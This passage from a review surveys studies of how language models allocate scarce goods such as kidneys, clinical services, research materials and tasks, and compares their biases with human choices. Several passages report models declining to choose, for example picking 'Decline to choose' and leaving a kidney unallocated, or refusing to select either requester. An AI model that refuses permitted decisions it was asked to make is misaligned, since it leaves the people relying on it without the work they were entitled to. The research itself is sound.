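The model's preferences also differed systematically from those of human reviewers. It accepted 56 per cent of robotics papers, while the reviewers accepted 32 per cent, but only 12 per cent of learning theory papers, while the reviewers accepted 50 per cent. The papers it chose were on less novel topics and came more often from a small number of prestigious institutions. An outside limit can guarantee how many papers are accepted, but the conference still has to decide whether it agrees with the model's ranking.

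Not all newer models are lenient. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. For rejected papers, the median score was 4 from GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers, but 6 from Gemini. For accepted papers, the median was 6 from those three and 8 from Gemini. A conference that used the same cut-off for all three models would therefore accept many more papers if Gemini reviewed them.

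All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. But unlike the human scores, none of the models' scores reliably distinguished the papers chosen for a talk from the much larger group accepted as posters. Only 224 of the 13,718 papers in the full set (1.6 per cent) were chosen for a talk. If a conference had room for only that many papers, the models' scores would be of little use in choosing them, even if the cut-off were set correctly.

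## Experiments in which only one person can be chosen

A model that judges applicants separately has to infer how strict to be. If the prompt instead describes two people and a single place, the model can compare their claims and is told how many it can approve. The experiments below can show which allocation principle best describes a model's choices during a shortage, but not how the shortage changes those choices, because the number of places is always one.

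### Kidney choices when patients' claims conflict

Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients that people had judged in an earlier study. The patients differed in age, drinks per day before diagnosis or number of dependants, and nine of the pairs differed in only one of these. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

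When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models nearly always agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models agreed less with people about dependants. People preferred the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 chose the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but always gave the kidney to an 18-year-old with no dependants rather than a 32-year-old with two. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97 per cent of the time. Choices about dependants were also the most likely to change when the researchers altered the order of the pairs or of the two patients.

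The models' answers varied much less than people's. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of each model's. A patient whom a sizeable minority of people would choose may therefore have almost no chance if a hospital always consults the same model.

In a second experiment, the researchers used eight patients who differed in three ways: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day), and health (no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission). In another study, 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs of these patients. The table ranks the patients by the share of their contests they won. "Light" and "heavy" refer to drinking.

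| Rank | People, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 | Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, light, healthy | 30, light, healthy | 30, light, healthy |
| 2 | 30, light, cancer | 30, light, cancer | 30, light, cancer |
| 3 | 30, heavy, healthy | 30, heavy, healthy | 70, light, healthy |
| 4 | 70, light, healthy | 30, heavy, cancer | 70, light, cancer |
| 5 | 30, heavy, cancer | 70, light, healthy | 30, heavy, healthy |
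| 6 | 70, light, cancer | 70, light, cancer | 30, heavy, cancer |
| 7 | 70, heavy, healthy | 70, heavy, healthy | 70, heavy, healthy |
| 8 | 70, heavy, cancer | 70, heavy, cancer | 70, heavy, cancer |

People and models agreed on the top two and bottom two candidates, but disagreed when one candidate was younger but another drank less. People generally put age first, but they ranked a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks above a 30-year-old who has a history of cancer and has five drinks a day. The DeepSeek models ranked even that 30-year-old above every 70-year-old.

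DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 came close to a *lexical ordering*, in which one attribute decides and the others only break ties. DeepSeek R1's results imply that it chose the younger patient in about 96 per cent of the pairs that differed in age. Llama 3.3 chose the lighter drinker about as consistently, whatever the patients' age or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a marginal case, because the patients it ranked fourth and fifth were chosen in 50 and 49 per cent of their pairings and swapped places when the researchers changed how much randomness the model used.

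The experiment can't establish that any ordering is lexical, because each attribute has only two values. If a model gives great weight to a 40-year age gap, it will choose the younger patient every time, even if it would trade age against other attributes at a smaller gap. A test with patients aged 30 and 33 would help to distinguish a lexical ordering from a heavy weight on age.

The favoured attribute also depended on the format. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku generally put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age strictly first when each pair came in a new conversation.

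A third experiment used cases from the study of stable moral preferences by Boerstler and colleagues. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90 per cent of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When attributes conflicted, most models often chose the patient that most people had rejected. They seldom favoured a patient with more serious crimes on their record for having more child dependants or drinking less, although people sometimes did. They also gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain (total benefit) and the hours the patient could work afterwards (social usefulness), and less to time on the waiting list (first come, first served).

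### Coin flips and training on human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". People used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though far less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with four other answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or more information is needed. The models rarely chose any of these either.

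The researchers also tried *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples to imitate. They trained four small open-weight models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more decisions from each person. With only the two patients as options, the models' accuracy rose from 54–58 per cent to 69–77 per cent. With a coin flip as a third option, it rose from 41–46 per cent to 56–66 per cent.

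Fine-tuning brought the models' general tendencies closer to people's. The models chose the lighter drinker more often than before, and the patient with fewer dependants less often. But even the best model only matched a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no rules) fitted to the same data.

The models also learned to flip coins but did not learn when people do. None of the four had chosen the coin before training. Afterwards they chose it often, but in over 60 per cent of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also did not choose it in more than three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin. Some of this error was unavoidable because the prompts did not identify which of the 132 people the model was supposed to imitate.

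Giving a model examples of one person's decisions did not solve the problem. The researchers showed the larger models 20 choices by the same person and asked them to predict the next 20. Accuracy in choosing between the two patients rose from 58 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 61 to 57 per cent for GPT-4o. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices was right 77 per cent of the time.

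### Responsibility as a reason for priority

Three of the same researchers later got nearly the opposite result on randomising in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They examined whether models hold patients responsible for their illness and whether that affects who gets the kidney. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Seven were tested both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for a total of 19 configurations.

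Every case had a Patient A with no unhealthy habits and a Patient B who drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. In the first experiment, the researchers told the models that Patient A had been selected because of Patient B's behaviour. The models rated Patient B's responsibility from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with people's ratings from an earlier study.

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Models with extended reasoning | Models without it |
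|---|---|---|---|
| The unhealthy behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not being selected | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The average across all 19 configurations for the behaviour itself was 4.43, almost the same as people's 4.42. When Patient B had given up the habit after diagnosis, both models and people still considered the patient responsible for the past behaviour but much less responsible for missing out on the kidney.

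In the second experiment, the models had to decide which patient should get the kidney. In every case, Patient B had given up the habit, and a doctor expected Patient B not to relapse, and to recover as well and live as long as Patient A. Anyone who accepts this forecast has no medical reason to prefer Patient A, unlike in the drinks-per-day cases.

People gave the kidney to Patient A 67.6 per cent of the time and to Patient B 3.2 per cent, and otherwise left the choice to chance. Models with extended reasoning chose Patient A in 9.4 per cent of cases, and those without it in 24.7 per cent. Across all model configurations, 82.6 per cent of answers were "Decide Randomly". Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose Patient A and never randomised. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to people's overall pattern, but chose Patient B in about a fifth of cases.

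The prompts also varied whether the patients had known that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. The table shows the average rating for all models at the two extremes, on a scale from 1 to 7. For people, the table gives only overall averages because their answers barely changed with this information.

| | Models: patients knew the risk | Models: no easy access to the information | People: overall |
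|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the behaviour | 6.38 | 3.87 | 5.95 |
| Patient B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 5.17 |
| Missing out is Patient B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 4.84 |
| Deciding by the behaviour would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 3.90 |
| Kidney goes to Patient A | 24.2% | 7.5% | 67.6% |

The first column provides the best evidence that the models separate responsibility from priority. When the patients knew the risk, the models considered Patient B about as responsible as people did, but chose Patient A just over a third as often. Lower ratings of responsibility therefore can't explain the difference. The models were less willing than people to say that missing out was Patient B's own fault, and agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on this basis.

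Desert still had some influence, since the share of kidneys going to Patient A fell by about two-thirds when the patients had no easy way to learn of the risk. The effect was much the same when they were told that the behaviour was safe, and it made little difference whether this false advice came from a person or an AI system.

Extended reasoning made the models' views of responsibility more like people's but their choices less so. Across the seven models tested with and without it, extended reasoning raised ratings of responsibility for missing out by 0.56 points on average, while the share of random choices rose from 81.5 to 88 per cent. Most of the increase in random choices came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose Patient A in 33 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 2 per cent with it, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 59 to 46 per cent. The other five chose Patient A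 no more than 5 per cent of the time either way, so reasoning could do little to make them randomise more.

To learn why the models randomised, Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 decisions along with the model's reasoning or explanation. In 279 of them, the model had rated Patient B highly responsible and still left the choice to chance. In 97 per cent of those cases, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. This fits a principle of equal chances, but the researchers classified the texts mainly by keyword, and almost any defence of a lottery will mention fairness. Stated reasons can also leave out what drives a decision, as the CV-screening experiments showed.

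Some models gave smoking more weight when it had a medical consequence. The researchers also tested lung cancer treatment and hip replacements, and the prompt for the hip cases explained that smoking increases the risk of infection and poor wound healing. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 randomised every kidney and lung case but chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of the hip cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the non-smoker in 33 per cent of the kidney cases and 73 per cent of the hip cases. This suggests that these two models count smoking against patients because they expect smokers to benefit less, not to punish them. Across all the models, the difference between the three treatments was not statistically significant.

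### Why the two studies disagree about randomising

Differences in wording alone might explain why one model never flips a coin in one kidney study while another almost always decides randomly in a different one. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by changing only the third option. They used five models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning.

| Third option | Share of answers |
|---|---|
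| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% |

Wording therefore explains little of the disagreement, which the researchers attribute to the kinds of patients each study used. In the earlier study, the patients usually differed in facts that many people consider relevant, such as age, so a model had an acceptable reason to prefer one of them. In the later study, the patients differed only in past behaviour, and the prompt ruled out any effect of that behaviour on the outcome. A model that treats blame as an unfair criterion then had no other reason to prefer one of them.

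This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study also differed only in drinking, and the models generally chose the lighter drinker instead of flipping a coin. The prompts for those pairs did not say that both patients had the same life expectancy, so the models may have chosen the patient they expected to do better. If so, the sentence about equal prospects explains the different results, rather than the fact that the patients differed only in behaviour.

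The models' earlier answers may also have contributed, since models could see their previous choices in the main version of both studies. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, randomising fell from 83 to 64 per cent. When Dickerson and colleagues did this, three models flipped a coin slightly more often, but only in pairs that differed only in drinking. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, now always flipped a coin in two of those pairs. In each study, seeing earlier choices seems to have pushed models further towards what they were already doing, which would have exaggerated the contrast between the results.

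The two studies also tested different models. Only Llama 3.3 is in both, and most of the models in the later study are at least a year newer. Developers may have trained the newer models to be more cautious about judging people. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same current models the 14 original pairs, with and without the sentence about equal prospects, but neither study did this. It is also unknown whether the newer models would randomise between patients who differ only in age or dependants, or among more than two patients.

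In the rewording test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third option every time, even when it was "Decline to choose", which leaves the kidney unallocated. Their results are equally consistent with favouring equal chances for the patients and with avoiding a choice based on blame. The overall drop from 79 to 59 per cent suggests that, for some of the other models, the choice depended on whether the option was a lottery.

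### Race and social status in choices between equal patients

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) tested one model, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offered as gpt-5-chat-latest on 8 October 2025. The model chose between two patients for one of seven services, such as a specialist appointment, a place in a home-monitoring programme or financial help from a hospital's charity. It could not choose a lottery instead. The instructions stated that the patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit.

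The patients differed in age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, connections to the hospital's leaders, public profile and history of donations to the hospital. The researchers created a patient for each of the 8,748 possible combinations of these attributes. For each service, they paired patients at random, requiring each pair to differ in at least two attributes. This produced 30,618 choices. The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100.

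The researchers estimated the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant. The last column of the table shows how much each attribute changes a patient's chance of being chosen over a patient with the comparison attribute. An even chance would be 50 per cent.

| Attribute | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.5 | +30.7 |
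| Black | White | 8.1 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.8 | +12.8 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.7 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.4 | +6.8 |
| Dishevelled | Casually dressed | 1.9 | +3.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service work | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| Major donor | No donations | 0.09 | −18.0 |
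| High-status occupation | Hourly or service work | 0.06 | −19.5 |

An Indigenous patient would be chosen over an otherwise identical White patient about 81 per cent of the time. A person with a high-status job would be chosen over an otherwise identical service worker about 30 per cent of the time.

The model also chose the first-listed patient in 76.6 per cent of all pairs. Because the researchers had shuffled the profiles, a model unaffected by the order would have done so about half the time. The model's rate ranged from 61 to 87 per cent across services.

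This position effect helps explain why such large odds ratios go with more modest changes in percentage points. Suppose the model chooses the first-listed of two identical patients 90 per cent of the time. An attribute with an odds ratio of 16.5 would raise a first-listed patient's chance only from 90 to 99 per cent, but a second-listed patient's from 10 to 65 per cent. The average would rise from 50 to 82 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if there were no position effect. Averaging over both positions keeps the comparison between groups fair, but each patient's result still depends heavily on who comes first in the prompt.

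### Priority for the disadvantaged or a way to break ties

The model may give priority to people it associates with disadvantage. It favoured Black patients, women and people with lower-status jobs in all seven services. Its priority scores followed the same pattern, with Indigenous patients scoring 16.9 points higher than White patients on average, and people with high-status jobs scoring 16.7 points lower than service workers. If the model had considered the patients equal and picked one only because it had to, it could have given them nearly the same score.

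The results also rule out some other principles. Reciprocity would favour people who had given money to the hospital, but major donors lost most of the time. Instrumental value would favour surgeons, who can treat others. Gandhi and Balas checked this separately and found that surgeons had better odds of being chosen than chief executives, bankers and lawyers, but only about a tenth of a service worker's odds.

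If the model follows a principle, however, it is more complicated than giving priority to the disadvantaged. The model slightly favoured service workers over unemployed people, who are usually worse off. Its choices don't clearly fit a youngest-first rule either, because it strongly favoured 60-year-olds over 90-year-olds but did not significantly favour 30-year-olds over 60-year-olds.

Alternatively, the model may have used these attributes to break ties. It had to name one of two patients whom the instructions described as medically equal, and it could not recommend a lottery. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that this forced choice can turn social details, or a patient's place in the prompt, into tie-breakers and may exaggerate the bias. The model's strong preference for the first-listed patient supports this interpretation, because no ethical principle recommends favoring a patient for being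 listed first.

The high scores for favoured patients are weaker evidence against a tie-break than they seem. The model gave its choice and both scores in the same answer, and the chosen patient had the higher score in 95.1 per cent of cases. It may have picked a patient for a trivial reason and then produced scores to match. Consistent answers to repeated prompts don't rule out a tie-break either, since a model can break ties the same way each time.

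Even a tie-break can have serious consequences if a hospital uses it thousands of times. But the two interpretations predict different choices between medically unequal patients. A model that only breaks ties should let a small difference in expected benefit override race and occupation, whereas one that gives substantial priority to disadvantaged groups should sometimes accept a worse medical outcome to help them. Gandhi and Balas kept medical benefit equal throughout, so their data can't show how much of it the model would give up. Adding a lottery would be another useful test, especially since GPT-5.5 chose to randomise all 90 of its decisions when Hosseini and colleagues collected the models' explanations. GPT-5.5 is a newer model and faced a different kind of case, so this version of GPT-5 may not have done the same.

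### Requests for research materials

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) found a similar preference for disadvantaged people in a non-medical setting. The models they tested acted as a professor who receives two requests for a paywalled journal article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV, and can grant only one. The shortage is artificial, because a professor could email the same article to both people.

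Each pair had one requester from the Global North (32 mostly rich countries) and one from the Global South (80 mostly poorer ones), both with the same academic position. The researchers tested every such pair of countries in both orders, with four academic positions and three kinds of material, for a total of 307,200 prompts across five models.

| Model | Chose the Global South requester | Estimated share if both countries had equal income |
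|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models seem to have used the country as a sign of need. They chose requesters from Rwanda and Ethiopia nearly every time, but usually passed over those from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are also on the Global South list. Among Global South countries, requesters from a country ten times richer had about 90% lower odds of being chosen. Once income is equal, little of the preference for the Global South remains, and GPT-4o's reverses (last column). The two small models favoured the Global North even at equal income.

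Listing order also affected choices here, especially Llama's. Llama chose the first-listed requester in 95 per cent of prompts when that requester was from the Global North and in 55 per cent when that requester was from the Global South.

AlDahoul and colleagues note that choosing the needier of two otherwise identical requesters can be a defensible way to break a tie. Their instructions encouraged the models to find such a reason by asking for an analysis of both people and warning against arbitrary decisions. Claude still selected neither person in 3.3 per cent of its answers, usually on the grounds that a decision based on nationality would be discriminatory. In most of its other answers, it chose a person based on nationality.

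In a second experiment, four people from the same country but at different stages of an academic career made the request. GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini chose the PhD candidate more than 93 per cent of the time for each kind of material. Claude usually chose the PhD candidate for articles but the tenured professor for the CV. The prompts may have helped the PhD candidate, since they mentioned dissertation research but gave no purpose for the professor's or the postdoctoral researcher's request. The models rarely chose the undergraduate, and in 353 of the 355 cases where they did, the undergraduate was listed first.

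### The missing comparison with enough places for everyone

None of these four studies shows that scarcity caused the preferences it found, because none compared a model's rankings with and without a shortage. A model might rank younger patients, service workers or people from poor countries first no matter how many places there are.

In a pilot study, AlDahoul and colleagues sent each model one request at a time, with no limit on how many it could grant. Every model approved every request, whichever country it came from. These approvals give no information about priority, just as a hospital that admits ten patients to ten places doesn't show whom it would admit first if it had fewer. The pilot also removed both the limit and the competing request, so any difference between its results and those of the main experiment could come from having to compare requests rather than from scarcity.

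A better test would keep both people in the prompt and change only the number of places. Gandhi and Balas asked for a priority score for each patient, so they could have repeated the same pairs with two appointments available. If Indigenous patients still scored about 17 points higher than White patients, the shortage would not have created the preference. If the gap disappeared, the preference would have depended on there being only one appointment. A further version with one appointment and a lottery option would then be needed to tell whether the cause was the shortage itself or the requirement to choose one patient.

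## Experiments in which models divide or use up a limited supply

A kidney can go to only one patient, but a hospital can split a budget, a stock of medicine or a nurse's week among many. A model that divides a supply has to decide how much each person gets. Researchers can also change the size of the supply to see whether the model behaves differently.

### Four criteria for dividing the same items

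Suppose a hospital can lend Ada and Ben an adjustable bed, a wheelchair and a monitor when they go home. Each rates how much each item would help them. The equipment is invented, but the ratings come from an example in Hosseini and Khanna's *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025).

| | Bed | Wheelchair | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

A share's value to each person is the sum of that person's ratings for the items in it, so the bed and monitor together are worth 80 to Ada and 60 to Ben. Each of four common criteria leads to a different division.

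| Criterion | Aim | Ada gets | Ben gets | Worth to Ada | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal shares* | Smallest gap between what people's own shares are worth to them | Monitor | Bed | 35 | 35 |
| *Envy-freeness* | Nobody prefers another person's share to their own | Bed | Wheelchair | 45 | 40 |
| *Maximin* | Highest possible value for the lowest share | Bed | Wheelchair, monitor | 45 | 65 |
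| *Total benefit* | Highest sum | Bed, monitor | Wheelchair | 80 | 40 |

The equal division leaves the wheelchair in the storeroom. Lending it to Ben would raise his share from 35 to 75 without reducing Ada's, but the shares would no longer be equal. The envy-free division leaves the monitor unused, and lending out all three items always causes envy. Ada would rather have Ben's two items, which are worth 55 to her, under the maximin division, and Ben would rather have Ada's under the total-benefit division.

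Envy-freeness compares each person's ratings only with that same person's other ratings, so it works even if 40 points mean something different to Ada and to Ben. The other three criteria require everyone's ratings to be on a common scale. None of the four takes account of how ill anyone is unless the ratings do. Maximin, for example, helps the person with the smallest share, who may not be the sickest.

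### Proposing a division and picking one from a list

Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) ten division problems that people had answered in an earlier study. The models had to find the fairest division, and each model tried each problem 100 times.

In one problem, three people share three items and five units of money. The best match gives them items worth 45, 40 and 45. If the person with 40 also gets all the money, everyone ends up with 45. This does not reduce the total benefit, which is 135 however they split the money. Of the human participants, 55 per cent proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it 8 per cent of the time and Gemini 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never did.

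In another problem, the equal division met none of the other criteria. A third of people still proposed it, but the models did so in only one of their 400 answers. Across the ten problems, the models mostly proposed divisions that were envy-free or that left no way to help one person without hurting another, even when the shares were quite unequal.

The researchers then let the models pick from a list of four or five divisions, most of which people had often proposed. In the problem where GPT-4o had proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, GPT-4o and Claude each picked that division from the list more than 80 times in 100. Gemini and Llama hardly ever picked an equal division, and Gemini usually picked the division with the highest total.

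The models' explanations suggest why proposing and picking gave such different results. The models often went through the items one by one, giving each to whoever valued it most. With Ada and Ben, this gives Ada the bed and monitor and Ben the wheelchair, the division with the highest total. To find the equal division, a model has to consider giving Ada the monitor and Ben the bed, although neither is that person's favourite. The models also made errors of logic and arithmetic. When Hosseini and Khanna told them to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in only about 17 per cent of its answers, and the other models did worse.

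The allocation a model proposes can reflect how well it searches for options as much as what it favours. Its choices from a list are better evidence of the principle behind its decisions, and these choices suggest that GPT-4o and Claude favoured equality while Gemini favoured total benefit. Current models are much better at arithmetic, so the gap between what models propose and what they pick may have shrunk.

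### When a model accepts its own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, in a different role. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure and judged its own share. The researchers compared each model's 1,500 answers with those of 150 people who had faced the same cases.

In one case, the whole treasure is worth $241 to the model and its own share is worth $58. The other pirates' shares are worth $17, $73 and $93 to it. A *proportional* share would be worth at least a quarter of the total, or $60.25, so the model's share is $2.25 too small. The division isn't envy-free either, because the model values two of the other shares more than its own.

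Near misses matter because an exactly fair division may not exist when the items can't be cut up. Economists therefore use weaker criteria. A share can be proportional or envy-free "up to one item", meaning that it would meet the criterion if the person gained one more item or if a rival's share lost one. Another criterion is the *maximin share*, which is the most a person could be sure of getting if they sorted the items into four piles and had to take the worst. The table gives the percentage of shares that people and three of the models accepted.

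| What the share satisfies | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81 | 100 | 96 | 82 |
| Proportional | 66 | 47 | 48 | 58 |
| Proportional up to one item | 48 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Maximin share | 46 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 42 |
| Envy-free up to one item | 39 | 4 | 5 | 34 |

People and models both accepted envy-free shares most often and proportional shares next. But GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini almost never accepted the three weaker kinds, which people accepted about 40 to 50 per cent of the time. These two models differed from people mainly in how fair a share had to be for them to accept it. A model that negotiates for someone could therefore turn down a compromise that the person would have accepted.

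In some versions, the models could swap shares with another pirate and knew how much the others valued each share. When a swap could benefit both sides, people made one 48 per cent of the time and most of the models did so 85 per cent of the time. People made 17 per cent of the swaps that would help another pirate but leave the player worse off, while nearly all the models made none.

### "Fair", "acceptable" and disaster relief

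The models approved fewer shares when Han and colleagues asked whether a share was "fair" instead of "acceptable", although the wording affected the advanced reasoning models less. The models also approved less often when asked about the whole allocation instead of their own share.

Asking whether the model would like to swap changed the decision more fundamentally. People found 73 per cent of shares acceptable but kept only 31 per cent when they could swap. GPT-5.6-Terra changed less, finding 30 per cent acceptable and keeping 26 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 found 25 per cent acceptable but kept 46 per cent.

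The researchers read three models' written reasoning to see which criterion each answer relied on. When a model could see only its own share, it usually checked whether it had a quarter of the total. When it could see every share and could swap, it mostly considered its own gain, unless its share was already envy-free. So the question affected which criterion the models used, even though the items and their values came from the same kinds of cases.

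Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with a prize or disaster-relief supplies. The overall pattern held, but some models' responses changed a lot. When Phi-4 could see only its own share, it accepted every proportional share of the treasure but only 27 per cent of proportional shares of the relief supplies. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more lenient, and its approval of maximin shares rose from 7 to 43 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses barely changed.

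Like scarcity framing, the disaster setting suggests desperate need without reducing the number of items. It made one model stricter and another more lenient, so such a setting doesn't push all models in the same direction. The models were also judging their own shares, and might respond differently if they were dividing supplies among refugees.

### Sharing out work among unequal recipients

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model hands out tasks, which stand for job opportunities, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability, and gets nothing itself. The tasks are questions about general knowledge and mathematics, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. If a recipient fails a task, the allocator can give it to another.

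The researchers measured fairness with the *Gini coefficient*, a standard measure of inequality. If recipient i has received xᵢ tasks, there are n recipients and the average is x̄, then:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The sum compares every recipient with every other. If four recipients get three tasks each, the Gini coefficient is 0. If they get 6, 3, 2 and 1, it is 0.33. Efficiency is the number of successes divided by their total cost, where longer answers from recipients cost more. The final score is:

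score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

Giving most of the tasks to the strongest recipients raises efficiency but lowers fairness. The table compares three of the 20 models with simple rules that need no language model.

| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
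| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

The score doesn't exactly equal fairness times efficiency, perhaps because the researchers averaged the scores over the sequences. Giving each task to whoever had received the fewest beat all 20 models, and assigning tasks at random beat 15 of them.

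Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian preference, meaning that they put total output ahead of equality, but the results only partly support this. GPT-5-High distributed tasks very unequally, yet it was only slightly more efficient than the rule that spread them almost evenly and far less efficient than the rule that followed past returns. A model that cared only about output should have done better. Some of the inequality came from poor judgment about who was productive. The models saw public ratings of the recipients at the start, and several of the strongest general-purpose models relied on them too much, even when the recipients' results contradicted the ratings.

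The score also reflects a value judgment. It multiplies fairness by efficiency so that an allocator cannot do well by pursuing only one of them. Yet the rule that followed past returns had a fairness of 0.25 and still outscored every model, because its efficiency was so high. Halving fairness while doubling efficiency leaves the score unchanged, a trade-off many people would reject.

### Why shorter answers favoured efficiency

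Shi and colleagues also told some of the models to keep their reasoning short or to write only one sentence. Fairness fell and efficiency rose. DeepSeek-V3's fairness, for example, dropped from 0.59 to 0.45 when it was told to write one sentence. The researchers attribute this to models choosing the efficient option by default and needing to think before they give weight to equality.

This is plausible, because a model needs only a few words to name the strongest recipient but more to identify someone who has had little work and decide whether that matters. In the kidney experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, longer reasoning also moved some models from ranking patients towards giving them equal chances. But the allocator could see its last three turns, including its own reasoning, so shorter answers may have affected its choices by leaving it with fewer notes. The experiment did not separate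 this effect from that of reasoning less.

By contrast, promising a reward for equal distributions or threatening a penalty for unequal ones in the prompt raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Fairness rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 when the prompt appealed to social norms or to fairness as a value. A hospital that shortened a model's answers to save money, or added a line about penalties to its instructions, could therefore unintentionally change who gets what.

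### Equal distribution and medical need

Dividing a supply equally can leave the neediest people without enough. Suppose the hospital has 12 doses of a drug for four patients. Hana, the sickest, needs six doses to recover, Ella needs three, Dev two and Ada one. The 12 doses would cover all four patients, but an equal split gives each of them three. Hana gets three too few and does not recover, while Dev and Ada together get three more than they need.

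Six doses are not enough to treat all four patients. Giving priority to need means treating only Hana, who uses the entire supply. Saving the most lives means treating the other three. An equal split gives each patient one and a half doses, which is enough only for Ada.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, studied how models handle conflicts between ethical principles in medicine. They wrote 208 cases with the help of GPT-4.1, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them for realism. Each case offered two defensible options that served different principles: *autonomy* (respecting the patient's decision), *beneficence* (improving the patient's health), *non-maleficence* (avoiding harm) or *justice* (sharing scarce resources fairly). Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, had to choose option A or B without explaining why.

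All 11 models favoured options that represented justice, choosing them between 57 per cent (Qwen3-14B) and 70 per cent (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the time when they were available. The researchers divided justice into need, equity (correcting for barriers such as distance or language), equality and overall benefit. The models' choices for justice most often reflected equality, and less often need or equity.

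Zhao and colleagues infer that the models may give too little weight to how ill a patient is. This inference has weaker support than the models' general preference for justice, because the reported comparisons are between justice and another principle, not between equality and need. The size of the equality group may also depend on how many cases offered that option.

The label "equality" is ambiguous too. The researchers applied it to concerns about whether a very expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable if it takes a disproportionate share of the budget. In the example with six doses, someone could refuse to give them all to Hana out of concern for equality, because one patient would take so much, or out of concern for total benefit, because the same doses could save three people.

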